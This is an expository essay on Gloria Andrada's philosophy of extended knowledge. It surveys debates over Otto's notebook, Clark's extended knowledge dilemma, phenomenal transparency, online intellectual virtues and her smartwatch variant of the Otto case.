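# Gloria Andrada on extended knowledge and epistemic complementarity

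## The question: when does someone who relies on a device know something?

Extended knowledge is knowledge produced by a thinking process that includes something outside the body, such as a notebook, a phone or a smartwatch. The idea grew out of an older debate in the philosophy of mind about whether thinking can extend beyond the skull, and has had its own literature since about 2010. In *Epistemic complementarity* (2021), Gloria Andrada proposed that using a device well need not resemble using one's own memory well, and that what good use requires depends on the person, the device and the social setting together.

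The example at the centre of both debates comes from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's *The extended mind* (1998). Two people hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York and decide to go. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, in a mild form in most retellings, and carries a notebook everywhere, in which he writes down what he learns and looks up what he needs. He finds the address in it and walks there too. Inga surely believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, since most of what anyone believes at a given moment is in storage. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook.

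The case raises the question of whether the notebook is part of Otto's thinking or only something he uses, and the question of whether Otto knows the address. Answering one does not settle the other. A visitor who looks up the museum once in a guidebook may well know where it is, though nobody supposes that the guidebook is part of her mind. And someone could accept that the notebook is part of Otto's memory but deny that it gives him knowledge, because ordinary memory also produces many beliefs that are not knowledge.

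### Is the notebook part of Otto's thinking?

Extended cognition is the thesis that things outside the body can, under some conditions, be literal parts of a person's thinking. Clark and Chalmers argued for it with what philosophers now call the parity principle: if a process would count as cognitive if it happened in the head, it also counts as cognitive when it happens outside the head.

Clark and Chalmers led up to the principle with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had calculated that rotating a shape 90 degrees with the game's button takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players also use the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to place it. If a brain implant rotated shapes as fast as the button does, most people would call that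 thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

Michael Wheeler, in *Breaking the Waves*, explains how to apply the principle correctly. One starts from the actual system, Otto plus notebook, and imagines something inside a skull that does exactly the notebook's job in exactly the notebook's way. If that inner thing would count as part of a mind, so does the notebook. The principle is easily misread as a claim that the notebook works the way Otto's brain does, but it makes no such claim, so the obvious differences between paper and neurons don't refute it. The procedure doesn't explain, however, why anyone should count the imagined inner notebook as part of a mind. Clark answers that common sense can judge. Wheeler doubts this, on the plausible ground that common sense already takes minds to be inside heads.

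Clark and Chalmers offered a more definite test by listing what makes Otto's case so clear. When his notebook would be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it. He can get the information in it without difficulty, and he automatically accepts what he reads there. They added that he had consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, but they were unsure that this matters, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing. Later writers usually work with three conditions drawn from the list: availability, easy access and more or less automatic endorsement.

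Critics can point out that a thief could take the notebook, or that Otto showers without it. Clark and Chalmers answer that nobody says Inga's beliefs vanish when she sleeps or drinks too much. Critics can also object that Otto has to look at a page, whereas Inga simply remembers. Clark and Chalmers reply that this assumes what is in dispute, because if Otto and the notebook form one system, reading the page is a flow of information within it. Memory's defenders find the answer about interruptions hard to fault, but in neither answer do Clark and Chalmers say much about how differently the notebook and Inga's memory work.

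John Sutton, in *Exograms and Interdisciplinarity* (2010), treated those differences as central. He sorted defences of extended cognition into a first wave, which rests on parity, and a second, which rests on what he called the complementarity principle. On this principle, the outer parts of a thinking system need not copy the inner ones and may contribute by being different. He drew on the psychologist Merlin Donald's contrast between the brain's memory traces ("engrams") and external symbols ("exograms"). External symbols typically last longer, hold more, move more easily between media and settings, and can be retrieved in more ways. Brain traces, at least on the connectionist models Sutton has in mind, blend and interfere with one another, and later experience reshapes them. Notebooks help people because brains are poor at keeping separate items fixed, while an entry in Otto's notebook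 stays the same until he changes it.

A historical case illustrates the principle better than Otto does. Sutton takes it from Evelyn Tribble's research on the theatres of Shakespeare's London. Between 1594 and 1597 a leading actor, Edward Alleyn, had to master about 71 roles, more than fifty of them new, and actors of the time did not have the full text of the plays. They had scripts with minimal cues, and probably a large sheet on the wall that set out the scenes and entrances. Scholars had been puzzled by how little these documents contained, but on Tribble's reading they worked because they contained so little. An actor could see at a glance where he had to be, and the stage, the verse and the other players prompted the rest. The sheet did not do the job of an actor's memory. On this view, Otto's notebook, which stands in for a memory he is losing, is a special case of complementarity.

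The second wave also treats extension as a matter of degree. It examines how closely a person and a device work together, rather than how much the device resembles the brain, and this varies along several dimensions. A device may be always at hand but seldom trusted, for example. Many cases are therefore uncertain, but this does not worry Sutton, who wants to map the ways people and things combine and does not need a single mark of the mental. Andrada likewise holds that a highly integrated device is a genuine part of the person's cognitive system, while a less integrated one is a tool or a support. Clark and Chalmers had already conceded some of this in the first wave. They allowed that talk of belief applies less and less clearly as the features of Otto's case drop away, for instance to someone who owns a personal organiser but often answers "I don't know" without opening it.

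Wheeler presses a serious objection to the second wave. Someone who thinks that all cognition happens in the head can accept every difference that Sutton lists and still conclude that the brain does the thinking while the notebook supports it. Showing that two things work well together because they differ does not show that both are parts of a mind. In *Epistemic complementarity*, Andrada assumes that extended cognition is real and common, without trying to answer this objection, and asks what follows for knowledge.

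### Does Otto know the address?

A lucky guess can be true without being knowledge, so knowing takes more than a true belief. One well-known proposal, reliabilism, is that the belief must come from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Otto would easily meet this condition if he copies addresses with care. But reliability alone doesn't seem to be enough, and the standard illustration is a case that Duncan Pritchard published in 2010 and Clark (2015) retells in *What 'Extended Me' Knows*.

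A man called Temp forms his beliefs about the temperature of a room by reading a thermometer on the wall. The thermometer is broken, but a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room always matches its reading. Temp's beliefs are therefore always true, and his method is completely reliable. Still, he does not seem to know the temperature, because the match between his beliefs and the room does not come from any ability of his. Clark remarks that the temperature truths "are tracking him", when he should be tracking them.

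To explain why ability matters even when the beliefs are true regardless, Clark borrows one reason from the philosopher John Greco, who observes that people value success through ability above success through luck. Spectators would stop admiring a darts player if they learned that her darts steered themselves to the bull's-eye. Ability also matters for a practical reason. If the helper falls ill, Temp will go wrong without warning, and so will everyone who relies on him. We call people knowers partly to tell others whom they can depend on, and when.

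Pritchard turned the thought into a requirement, in a weak and a strong version. On the weak version, a person knows something only if her true belief comes from a reliable process that is integrated with her other ways of forming beliefs, so that her success is creditable to her own cognitive ability to a significant degree. On the strong version, it must be creditable *primarily* to her ability. Pritchard preferred the weak version, and his case of Jenny shows why. Jenny gets off a train in an unfamiliar town, asks the first person she meets for directions, and learns the way from this reliable informant. Most of the credit belongs to the informant, but Jenny contributes enough to meet the weak requirement, because she would not have asked an obvious tourist or believed an obvious falsehood. The strong version would rule out much of what people ordinarily learn from one another, and presumably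 much of what they learn from devices, where much of the success is due to the device.

The weak version states only a necessary condition, so meeting it does not guarantee knowledge. Clark's twist on Temp's story shows how little may be needed to meet it. Suppose the helper takes every Wednesday off. Temp notices that plans depending on the temperature tend to fail on Wednesdays, so he stops trusting the thermometer that day. Clark thinks Temp now seems to satisfy the weak requirement. That is open to doubt, since the helper still produces the match on the other six days. But Temp's trust now varies with the reliability of his source, which it did not do before.

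That sensitivity is half of what Andrada means by minimal epistemic hygiene. Clark's phrase "epistemic hygiene" covers the practices that keep a person's belief-forming reliable. Andrada's minimum is that the process be reliable and that there be some reaction when its reliability changes. The helper makes the original Temp's process reliable, but Temp would not react if it failed. Andrada adds that too much hygiene can do harm. If Otto verified every address before setting out, his notebook would be of little use to him.

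Hygiene can be active or passive. It is active when the person pursues it through her own attention, for example by finding out why a source is reliable, inspecting the method that produced a piece of information, or checking that the equipment works. It is passive when automatic processes or habit maintain it, as when people rely less on their eyes in fog without needing to decide to. Andrada admits that the division is somewhat schematic. It also doesn't match the two sides of the traditional dispute about whether a believer must have access to the grounds that justify her belief, although the demands of active hygiene are closer to the view that she must.

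Inga's memory relies almost entirely on passive hygiene. It is much less clear whether Otto's notebook can do the same, and Clark fears that the more Otto inspects the notebook, the less it looks like a part of him.

### Andrada and her papers

Andrada holds a Ramón y Cajal fellowship, a competitive Spanish research award, at the Institute of Philosophy of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) in Madrid, according to her profile in the online directory PhilPeople. Her project there concerns technologies of the mind, cognitive development and human flourishing, according to CSIC's *Exposiciones. Investigaciones y Proyectos Ramón y Cajal* (2025). She completed her doctorate at the Autonomous University of Madrid in June 2020, after research visits to Edinburgh, Macquarie and Glasgow, according to her IFILNOVA page. She then taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, and was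 a researcher at Universidade NOVA de Lisboa from 2022 to 2025. Her papers on the subject, some of them co-authored, begin with *Mind the notebook* (published online in 2019), followed by *Transparency and the Phenomenology of Extended Cognition* (2020), *Epistemic complementarity* (2021), *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind* and *Extending knowledge-how* (both 2022), and *Varieties of transparency*, on AI systems (2023). In 2025 she and the epistemologist J. Adam Carter published *Mind-Technology Problems for Know-How Anti-Intellectualism*, and *Smart Moral Technologies and Anti-Intellectualism about Abilities* is a reply to it.

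## Does checking a device stop it from being part of your thinking?

Clark traces the problem to the way Pritchard retells Otto's story. In the original, Otto carries a notebook and uses it. In Pritchard's version, he realises that his memory is fading and deliberately starts using the notebook to compensate. This change lets Pritchard credit Otto with intellectual virtue, since a person who cared less about the truth would have put up with the loss. Pritchard also doubts that Otto could know anything through the notebook if he had no idea that it was reliable, or why. Clark replies that he and Chalmers left the decision out on purpose. People don't normally assess their own memory and decide to use it. It works unnoticed, unlike a notebook that Otto has to manage carefully.

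From this Clark builds what he calls the extended knowledge dilemma:

1. Either Otto consciously treats the notebook as something whose reliability needs his care, or he does not.
2. If he does, the notebook looks at that moment like external equipment. It may give him knowledge, but it is not part of his thinking.
3. If he does not, the notebook may be part of his thinking, but it seems unable to give him knowledge, because his success owes too little to his own ability.
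4. So we can have "knowing Otto or extended Otto, but not both".

The conclusion would trouble philosophers of mind as well as epistemologists. Clark finds it odd that a device could extend someone's beliefs but never her knowledge.

Andrada notes that the argument fails if the conscious attention that knowledge requires is different from the kind that makes a notebook look external. There is some reason to think they differ, since Pritchard's Otto reflects when he adopts the notebook, whereas the reflection that counts against extension happens during use. If one careful decision were enough for knowledge, Otto could make it and then use the notebook out of habit, without thinking about it. Clark partly accepts this, since he says that active care is typical of our early encounters with a tool and works against extension only for a time. But he doesn't want knowledge to have to wait for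 such a stage. In an example he takes from Fred Adams, cataract patients with replacement lenses can learn about the world through them straight away, without any idea of why the lenses are reliable.

### Clark's answer: the brain does the checking

Pritchard softened his demand. He allowed that a new device may become part of a person's abilities if she would respond when its output conflicted with her other sources. Orestis Palermos similarly asks only that she be able to notice when something has gone wrong. Clark thinks even this is too demanding if the noticing has to be conscious. He uses a theory of the brain called predictive processing to show how the noticing could happen without awareness.

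On this theory, the brain constantly predicts sensory signals and uses its errors to improve the predictions. But predictions can mislead. For example, the hollow back of a mask, seen from a modest distance, looks like a face with a protruding nose because long experience of ordinary faces outweighs the visual cues. The brain therefore also estimates how reliable each source is in the present conditions and weights it accordingly. Neuroscientists call this precision estimation.

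Clark applies the idea to a variant of Temp called Temp2. As with Temp, her hidden helper takes Wednesdays off. She never notices the pattern, but she sees the day of the week on her computer screen every morning, and her brain comes to associate the word "Wednesday" with bad information from the thermometer. On Wednesdays she may look at the thermometer and still fail to take in the reading. If the helper switched to Tuesdays, her brain would slowly adjust. Clark holds that Temp2 practises real epistemic hygiene, even though she never has to think about how she finds out the temperature. Otto's brain can treat the notebook in the same way, giving an entry high or low weight just as it does with something he recalls unaided. Unlike the thermometer, the notebook also meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions for being part of his thinking.

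Clark adds that one could equally call this a sophisticated reliabilism, in which the brain can estimate how reliable its own sources are. He also allows for conscious scrutiny. Someone who gets an absurd total from a calculator can ask whether she mistyped a number or the calculator is faulty, and teachers can train students to test their sources. But he calls such scrutiny "simply icing on the cake" as far as having a mind is concerned.

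Temp2 is an invented case, and Clark supports it with evidence that people learn associations and even choose strategies unconsciously. This evidence makes her believable, but she has an advantage that Otto may lack. Her thermometer fails on a schedule that her brain can learn, whereas a single wrong address in an otherwise accurate notebook leaves no pattern. Otto could catch the mistake by comparing the entry with what he remembers, but he carries the notebook because he remembers so little.

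Naeem (2020), in *Is a subpersonal epistemology possible?*, raises a more general objection. Mechanisms in Temp2's brain may become sensitive to a bad source without enabling Temp2 herself to use it responsibly. Precision estimation also happens at levels of the brain that handle information such as the wavelength of light, far below anything like a belief, so it can hardly be what makes a process a source of knowledge. Naeem also doubts that Clark needs an unconscious substitute for care. Many cognitive processes have nothing to do with knowledge, so we should not expect the conditions for extending someone's thinking to match those for giving her knowledge. Otto's notebook might extend his thinking because it is handy and he trusts it, and give him knowledge because he could notice if it went wrong. This is persuasive, as long as Otto's noticing does not itself stop the notebook from being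 part of his thinking.

### Andrada's answer: care is compatible with extension

In *Mind the notebook*, Andrada rejects Clark's assumption that a device can extend a person's thinking only if they do not consciously encounter it. Most defenders of extended knowledge had accepted this assumption. Andrada compares Careful Otto and Careful Inga, who take conscious care over how they remember things, with oblivious versions of them.

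Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of Otto's memory because of what it does, described in the coarse terms of common sense. *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind* (Smart, Andrada and Clowes 2022), which restates Andrada's argument, says that memory, on this description, selectively stores information and retrieves it when the situation calls for it. Careful Inga's memory and oblivious Inga's both do this. Nobody would say that careful Inga's memory stops being part of her mind whenever she wonders whether to trust it. So although people usually rely on memory without thinking about it, that isn't what makes it memory. Careful Otto's notebook stores and retrieves information just as oblivious Otto's does, so if oblivious Otto's notebook is part of his memory, careful Otto's must be too. Andrada does not claim that the careful and oblivious characters are alike in every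 respect, and care may well affect what they know and how they know it.

This argument is especially hard for Clark to resist. He and Chalmers had already set aside the difference in experience between reading a page and simply recalling, and Smart and colleagues ask why another difference in experience should now matter. Andrada notes that in 2008 Clark called experience "no more than a clue" to whether cognition is extended. By 2015, he was treating a conscious encounter with the device as preventing extension.

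The argument has a limit. Suppose Careful Otto reads "53rd Street", suspects a mistake, and walks to 43rd Street. Then we can't use the entry to tell what he believed. Smart and colleagues explain the old condition of automatic endorsement by saying that we can credit Otto with the beliefs in his notebook only if he would generally act on them. Otto can meet this condition even if he sometimes checks an entry, as long as he usually goes along with it. He would fail it if he treated every entry as an open question, just as Inga would if she distrusted all her recollections.

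The argument also has force only for people who judge what belongs to a mind by likeness of function, because it rests on coarse functional roles. Andrada's later chapter, *Epistemic complementarity*, starts from the second wave, which drops that test, so Andrada needs a different reason for the same conclusion. On the second-wave view, outer parts of a thinking system need not resemble inner ones, so there is no reason to expect a notebook to go as unnoticed as memory does. This removes Clark's objection, but it doesn't show that the notebook is part of Otto's thinking, which still depends on how closely Otto and the notebook are integrated.

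### Attention, effort and different bodies

Andrada's *Mind the notebook* and her 2020 paper on transparency also draw on research into expert skill. The belief that practised people act without thinking owes much to Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who held in 1986 that skilled action is automatic and that people consciously monitor what they do when learning or in abnormal circumstances. Sutton and three co-authors have since described skill as building connections between thinking and doing. Barbara Montero reports on a classical guitarist who monitors his movements as he performs and thinks about what to do and when. She thinks experts don't attend to every detail, but that attending to some can help them.

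Attention need not feel like hard work either. Brian Bruya and Yi-Yuan Tang point to video games, crafts and meditation, which can take a lot of attention without feeling strenuous. Clark's own example of a tool that has not become part of its user is a new piece of software that someone is struggling with. Perhaps the struggle, rather than the attention alone, makes the software seem alien.

However, the guitarist is better evidence about attention than about checking. He is thinking about his playing, but he doesn't need to ask whether information from his guitar is accurate. Otto has to pay attention to read and interpret what he wrote, and he may also wonder whether an entry is out of date. We can learn little about that kind of doubt from studies of performers.

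In the 2020 paper, Andrada also criticizes philosophers' usual assumption that a tool becomes part of us when we notice it no more than we notice our own bodies. Iris Young described how some women in industrial Western societies experience their bodies as a burden, and nobody concludes that the bodies are not theirs. Andrada also considers people who cannot speak and who talk through speech-generating devices. They communicate 15 to 25 times more slowly than people who speak unaided, which often leaves them out of step with a conversation. Kathy Howery, who studied teenagers who use the devices, suggests that they may need more time from their listeners rather than better technology. Andrada argues that anyone who compares the experience with unaided speech will miss what it is like, and may refuse to call it extended cognition merely because it feels different. The two examples show that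 slowness and awkwardness are poor grounds for denying that a device is part of someone's thinking, though they don't prove that it is.

In 2020 Andrada still hoped that some kind of experience might distinguish the devices that extend us. She drew on Frédérique de Vignemont's account of the sense of owning one's body, which includes an urge to protect it. Otto might likewise feel at home with his notebook and be anxious not to lose it. In a 2022 paper with Paul Smart and Robert Clowes, she was much less hopeful about using experience as a test.

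### Can experience decide what belongs to the mind?

A tool is phenomenally transparent when its user attends to the task instead of the tool, as a skilled carpenter does with a hammer. (This differs from the transparency of AI systems, which concerns how far people can inspect their workings.) Wheeler and others have treated phenomenal transparency as a necessary condition for cognitive extension. Smart and colleagues reject this condition. Engineers can establish that a piston is part of an engine without asking about anyone's experience, and Smart and colleagues see no reason why the parts of a mind should be different. Researchers have also proposed that the cognition of spiders and slime moulds extends beyond their bodies. Those proposals may be wrong, but learning how a spider experiences its web would not settle the question.

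Breakdowns seem to support the condition. When a pen snaps during a long multiplication, the user suddenly notices the pen, and it stops being part of her calculating. Smart and colleagues reply that both happen because the pen no longer works. She keeps her ability to do long multiplication, since she can fetch another pen.

They also explain why transparency seemed so important. When someone calculates fluently on paper, we say that she can do long multiplication and hardly think about how she handles the pen and paper. If she fumbles, we notice the handling and hesitate to say that she can do the mathematics. On their account, cognition is extended when a person has an ability or a belief whose exercise depends on machinery that is partly outside her body. Transparency is common in such cases because people are often fluent with the tools they use, but it doesn't determine whether cognition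 is extended.

Julian Hauser and Naeem, in *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition*, defend the condition by refining it. They accept that a person can be conscious of something that is part of her thinking, but argue that it matters whether she relies on that consciousness to use it. A cognitive scientist who watches her own brain activity on a monitor is looking at her brain and also thinking with it, and she would think with it in the same way if the monitor showed someone else's. Her brain is therefore both opaque and transparent to her. The same holds when a blind person, who perceives a room through a camera that presses patterns onto her forehead, turns to a mirror and "sees" the device.

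The scientist's situation changes if she uses the display to suppress her alpha waves, because she is now controlling her brain through what she observes about it. But her brain remains part of her mind, since most of its processes carry on as before. Hauser and Naeem conclude that we should ask whether a given process is part of someone's thinking, rather than whether a given object is. They also allow that, if what counts is how someone is disposed to use a device, she can occasionally use it opaquely, much as a person who normally cycles to work sometimes takes the bus.

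On this view, Otto's checking doesn't seem to stop the notebook from being part of his thinking. When he reads "53rd Street" and thinks about the museum, he uses the notebook transparently, even if he is aware of its weight in his hand. When he doubts an entry because it is two years old, he treats the notebook as an object, but this is a separate process that doesn't change his ordinary reading. The reading can be extended while the checks help make its results knowledge. Clark's dilemma arises only if inspecting the notebook removes it from the process that gives Otto knowledge, and even these defenders of transparency give no reason to think an occasional check does that.

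Hauser and Naeem still disagree with Andrada about an Otto who weighs up each entry as he reads it. Her argument would count the notebook as part of his memory, provided that he generally acts on what he reads, and theirs would not. Andrada's position is stronger. Hauser and Naeem reason that a person who consciously attributes properties to a device places it on the world's side of the boundary between herself and the world. But this shows only where the boundary seems to her to be. In 2008 Clark himself refused to draw conclusions about whether cognition is extended from how things seem, and Hauser and Naeem do not discuss the spiders that make the inference look doubtful. Their account of Tetris also requires that players who rotate a shape just to see how it would fit do so without relying on conscious attention to the shape, and Hauser and Naeem admit that only further experiments could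 support this.

Clark's positive proposal is more defensible than his dilemma, since automatic monitoring can keep a belief-forming process working properly where errors follow a pattern. Clark has meanwhile turned to technology that fits neither description of Otto. White, Clark and colleagues (2025) find transparency and the conditions drawn from Otto's case ill-suited to "ambient smart environments", such as homes and classrooms where networked devices learn about people in the background. These environments have no explicit interface, and their occupants need not deliberately engage with the system, so they have no obvious equivalent of checking the notebook.

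## Judging the person, the device and the social setting together

If Otto can check his notebook without it ceasing to be part of his mind, we still need to know how much checking he must do to have knowledge. Philosophers have tended to answer by looking at ordinary memory, which requires very little checking.

### What does epistemic parity require?

Someone could accept Clark and Chalmers's parity principle and still deny that Otto knows what is in his notebook, just because it is a notebook. In *Extended Cognition and Epistemic Luck* (2013), Carter proposed an epistemic parity principle to rule this out. Under this principle, a person knows what she comes to believe through a process, wherever it takes place, if we would not hesitate to count it as giving her knowledge had it taken place in her head.

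Andrada holds that most work on extended knowledge assumes something like this, and that the assumption has led philosophers to expect the same engagement from the user of a device as from someone using an inner faculty. Inga does almost nothing to keep her memory reliable, so it seems Otto should not have to do more. Similar reasoning led Clark to allow only automatic hygiene. Andrada instead proposes the epistemic complementarity principle, which holds that a person who knows something through a device need not engage with it as she does with her inner processes, and that "different hygienic epistemic practices might be required for flexible extended knowing". This extends Sutton's complementarity principle to knowledge. If the differences between paper and neurons explain why a notebook helps Otto, they may also affect how he has to look after it.

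The charge is fair against Clark but much weaker against Carter's principle, which gives only a sufficient condition for knowledge. The principle doesn't imply that inner processes must be effortless, or that a process that fails the test cannot yield knowledge. Carter also compares only cases that are "epistemically symmetrical", meaning alike in every respect that matters to whether someone knows. If Inga had a store of information in her head that strangers could write in, she would need to be watchful, and Carter could agree that Otto should be just as watchful with his notebook.

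Andrada requires the same minimum of inner and extended processes, namely reliability and some reaction to changes in that reliability. She therefore accepts a shared standard but rejects the assumption that people must meet it through the same practices. One could consistently accept both her principle and Carter's.

Carter's own test case shows how hard it is to keep everything else equal. Otto reads in his notebook that he has a doctor's appointment at noon, which is correct. He doesn't know that a joker stole the notebook and set the day's other appointments back an hour, but overlooked this one. On the mainstream view, Otto does not know the time of his appointment, because he could easily have been wrong. Carter compares him with a man who misremembers his other appointments but clearly remembers the doctor's. This man seems to know, which suggests that the location of the memory makes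 a difference. That would be awkward for epistemic parity, but Carter does not give parity up, and asks both sides to re-examine their commitments. Perhaps the relevant difference is how easily someone could have changed the entry. Andrada's minimum doesn't settle the matter, because neither man reacts to a source that has become unreliable about that day's appointments.

### The person and the device

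Andrada proposes to work out what a device requires by examining the person, the device and the social setting in turn. For the first step, she borrows Louise Antony's distinction between two ways in which having a particular body can matter to the theory of knowledge. Ground-level effects concern how people with different bodies and abilities come to know things, while meta-level effects concern how a theorist's own body influences her theorising. For example, a philosopher who recalls things easily may treat this as the norm, and Andrada includes herself among those at risk of such assumptions.

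Evolution has tuned the senses to our surroundings, so a person whose senses work well has little to do to keep them reliable. We shouldn't assume the same is true of every device or every user. Andrada asks what a person's body and abilities contribute to the demands of using the device, not how meticulous the person is. The meta-level point only explains how philosophers might have overlooked this, and the case for her view has to rest on the ground-level differences.

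At the second step, Andrada separates two senses in which a device can be reliable. It can be robust, meaning that it keeps working, and its content can be accurate. A watch that never fails may still display the wrong address. We also have to ask how the device stores information and how easily someone can alter it. In *Online Intellectual Virtues and the Extended Mind*, Schwengerer (2020) imagines someone writing the address of a new Greek restaurant in Otto's notebook. Otto will probably go there when he next wants Greek food, and won't suspect that anyone planted the belief. Planting a belief in Inga's brain would take far more work.

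Much of the debate about online sources has focused on the user's character. Richard Heersmink argues that internet users should cultivate intellectual virtues such as carefulness and open-mindedness, and apply them with some understanding of how websites and search engines work. Andrada agrees that this matters, but denies that success depends on the individual alone.

Schwengerer supports Heersmink's proposal but finds that it conflicts with Clark and Chalmers's conditions for extended cognition. He imagines Gotto, a museum worker with a poor memory, who looks up historical events on his phone and repeats whatever he reads on the first websites. Gotto meets the conditions even though he is careless. Sgotto compares the results and chooses the most promising site, which takes longer. He is the better thinker, but because he no longer endorses what he finds automatically, the web is not part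 of his mind by Clark and Chalmers's test. Schwengerer therefore prefers a graded account of integration, also Heersmink's, in which trust is one of eight dimensions. Sgotto scores low on trust and ease of use, but he can still score well on others, such as how often he relies on the web.

In *Intellectual Virtues and Internet-Extended Knowledge*, Smart and Clowes (2021) reply that Google Search is a poor model for the internet as a whole. A search engine finds pages but leaves the user to judge whether they are true, so studying one makes the user's virtues look essential. Other systems do some of the checking. Wikipedia has mechanisms against malicious edits, and engineers have developed ways to detect implausible readings in sensor networks. Smart and Clowes also tested Google as a question-answering service by asking it ten history questions. It answered all ten correctly, though they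 admit that such a small test proves little. They think that governments and technology companies should carry some of the responsibility too.

They also doubt that high scores elsewhere can make up for low trust. Personalised search results may fit a user's habits closely and still be biased, and people tend to judge information true when it is easy to process. The features that integrate a device with its user can therefore also damage her standing as a knower. Smart and Clowes would rather people first use their intellectual virtues to find out which systems they can trust and for what purposes, after which they can accept the results automatically.

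Schwengerer (2021) answers in *Revisiting Online Intellectual Virtues* that carefulness means taking the right amount of care, somewhere between timidity and carelessness. A careful reader of a trustworthy encyclopedia will seldom question it, so readers need virtue even with good sources. He argues that personalisation and ease of use do harm only by making people too trusting, though he concedes that people may find this hard to prevent. He welcomes vetting sources beforehand but thinks virtue must also guide their later use. He rejects the suggestion that individuals should bear all the responsibility.

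Schwengerer is right about continuing care. Michael Lynch reported in 2016 that a search about the fate of the dinosaurs gave a creationist answer. When Smart and Clowes repeated the search in October 2020, they got a standard scientific one. The answer had improved, but the change shows that a verdict on an online source can go out of date. Vetting a source once does not guarantee that the user will react to changes in its reliability, as Andrada requires. Still, advice to take as much care as the situation demands is not very informative until we know what the situation demands. Andrada's model at least gives us factors to examine, many of them outside the user's character.

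### Other people's share of the work

The third step concerns the social setting. People learn to read, write and keep stored information in order from parents, teachers and institutions. Andrada argues that an individual has to do less for herself when these practices are good, and more when they are missing or unreliable.

Andrada also draws on Sanford Goldberg, who argues that someone who buys a device from a recognised manufacturer is entitled to expect that it was made to the relevant standards. The buyer may then trust its output without inspecting it, as long as the makers did follow the standards and the buyer follows the instructions and maintains the device. Goldberg also describes environments designed to make knowledge easier to acquire, such as classrooms, where someone has already screened the materials for the students.

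Goldberg is interested in whether a belief is justified, and holds that makers who break the rules can undermine the justification of someone who relies on their product. Andrada uses his idea more broadly, to show how other people's conduct changes how much effort the user must make. The entitlement can cover the accuracy of a watch's positioning system, but not a reminder the wearer entered under the wrong date.

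### Otto's smartwatch

Andrada tests the model on a new version of Otto. Smart Otto has mild dementia and always wears a smartwatch. When he comes across something worth remembering, he records a voice note. In the afternoon he carefully updates his plans and directions in a separate app, which gives him reminders. Once a fortnight he uses this information to meet Inga and go to the Museum of Modern Art.

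Besides affecting short-term memory, dementia can make it hard to start tasks, plan, find words and monitor one's own behaviour. Otto needs these abilities for his afternoon updates. Because he wears the watch, he is less likely to leave it behind, but the quality of its content depends on the apps and his own entries.

Suppose nobody has trained Otto to use the watch. He has no method for organising his notes, and no caregivers where he lives could teach him one. Using the watch is then very demanding, and Andrada thinks he might not gain knowledge from it at all. Training could greatly improve his position, but he might well still fail to notice if someone tampered with his reminders. An app could monitor for faults and alert him with a buzz, and other people could check the entries.

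Andrada therefore revises the case. Greg, Otto's caregiver, now goes through the plans with him each afternoon, and the watch buzzes when a reminder is due. She thinks this version is closer to real life, and that a philosopher who looked only for similarities with Inga's memory would miss most of what keeps Otto's beliefs reliable. She adds that people with healthy memories also depend on their surroundings, although we notice it less.

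The evidence Andrada cites on training is thin. She refers to a 2015 study of smartwatches in home-based dementia care for her claim that patients who successfully use a watch to compensate for poor memory depend on careful training. The study was a qualitative feasibility study consisting of a usability study with one patient and a review by a physician. It examined whether a watch that monitors physical health could alert professional caregivers to important events between their visits, which is a different use from Otto's. One patient also could not establish a general claim about training. A later review of 24 studies of wearables, smart-home systems and apps for people with dementia and their carers supports her claim better. It found that people often could not make use of commercial devices because they were complicated to set up and needed continuing support. The samples were small,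 though, and the studies did not assess what anyone knew.

### Is it still Otto's knowledge?

Few philosophers have replied directly to Andrada's chapter. In April 2025 its PhilArchive record listed one work that cites it, her own *Extending knowledge-how*. Such listings are incomplete, but the main objections come from Andrada herself or from related debates.

Andrada raises the most serious objection herself, citing Drayson and Clark's *Cognitive disability and embodied, extended minds*. Otto now depends so heavily on the watch and on Greg that he may lack the control that would make the thinking and the knowledge his own. Andrada answers that the knower need not always be the main source of control. She also says that working out how the dependence is distributed is a central challenge for her approach, so she acknowledges the problem more than she solves it.

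The problem is clearest if we compare Otto with Temp, whose hidden helper keeps the room's temperature in line with a broken thermometer. If Greg's corrections count as the reaction that minimal hygiene requires, it seems that the helper's vigilance should count too. But Temp does not seem to know the temperature. Andrada could reply that Otto and Greg update the watch together, whereas Temp does not interact with his helper. This is plausible, but it makes Otto's own share of the routine important, and that share will shrink as his dementia progresses. Eventually Otto may only respond to a buzz, and Greg may be the one who knows about the museum visit.

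Andrada's later commentary *Tinkering extended minds* (2023) helps a little. It responds to Tillmann Vierkant's book *The Tinkering Mind*, which distinguishes the direct way beliefs respond to evidence from the indirect, intentional ways people manage their own minds. Andrada asks why this distinction should matter so much. Direct control may differ only in feeling more automatic or working faster. She suggests that we could treat people's bodily interactions with their surroundings as direct cognitive interventions. If so, we should not discount Otto's control over what he will later believe merely because he exercises it by recording a voice note. But this covers only what Otto does himself, and Greg's contribution still needs a separate account.

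Carter and Andrada (2024), in *Intentional action, knowledge, and cognitive extension*, discuss a long tradition on which people control their intentional actions by knowing what they are doing. Philosophers in this tradition have usually assumed that such knowledge is in the head. If it can extend to a device, presumably control can too. This alone does not settle Otto's case, because the critic disputes whether he has the knowledge.

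Another worry is that the complementarity principle is too weak to decide cases. The principle is only that different practices "might" be necessary, and the three steps have no weights or threshold, so anyone who wants a verdict on Otto will have to supply a threshold. We can conclude that trained Otto is better placed than untrained Otto, but not how often Greg must check the entries before Otto knows. Andrada calls the chapter a set of first steps and leaves further conceptual and empirical work to be done. "Might" is enough for her argument against Clark, because she only has to block the inference from what memory needs to what a device needs. Pritchard's requirement that success be creditable to a person's ability "to a significant degree" is no more precise.

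### Does responsibility lead to relativism?

Cañas (2025), in *Agencia, relativismo y conocimiento extendido*, argues that theories of extended knowledge must accept relativism to explain how people are responsible for their beliefs. He criticizes Palermos and Pritchard and does not discuss Andrada, but his argument is relevant to any account that requires people to react when a source becomes doubtful.

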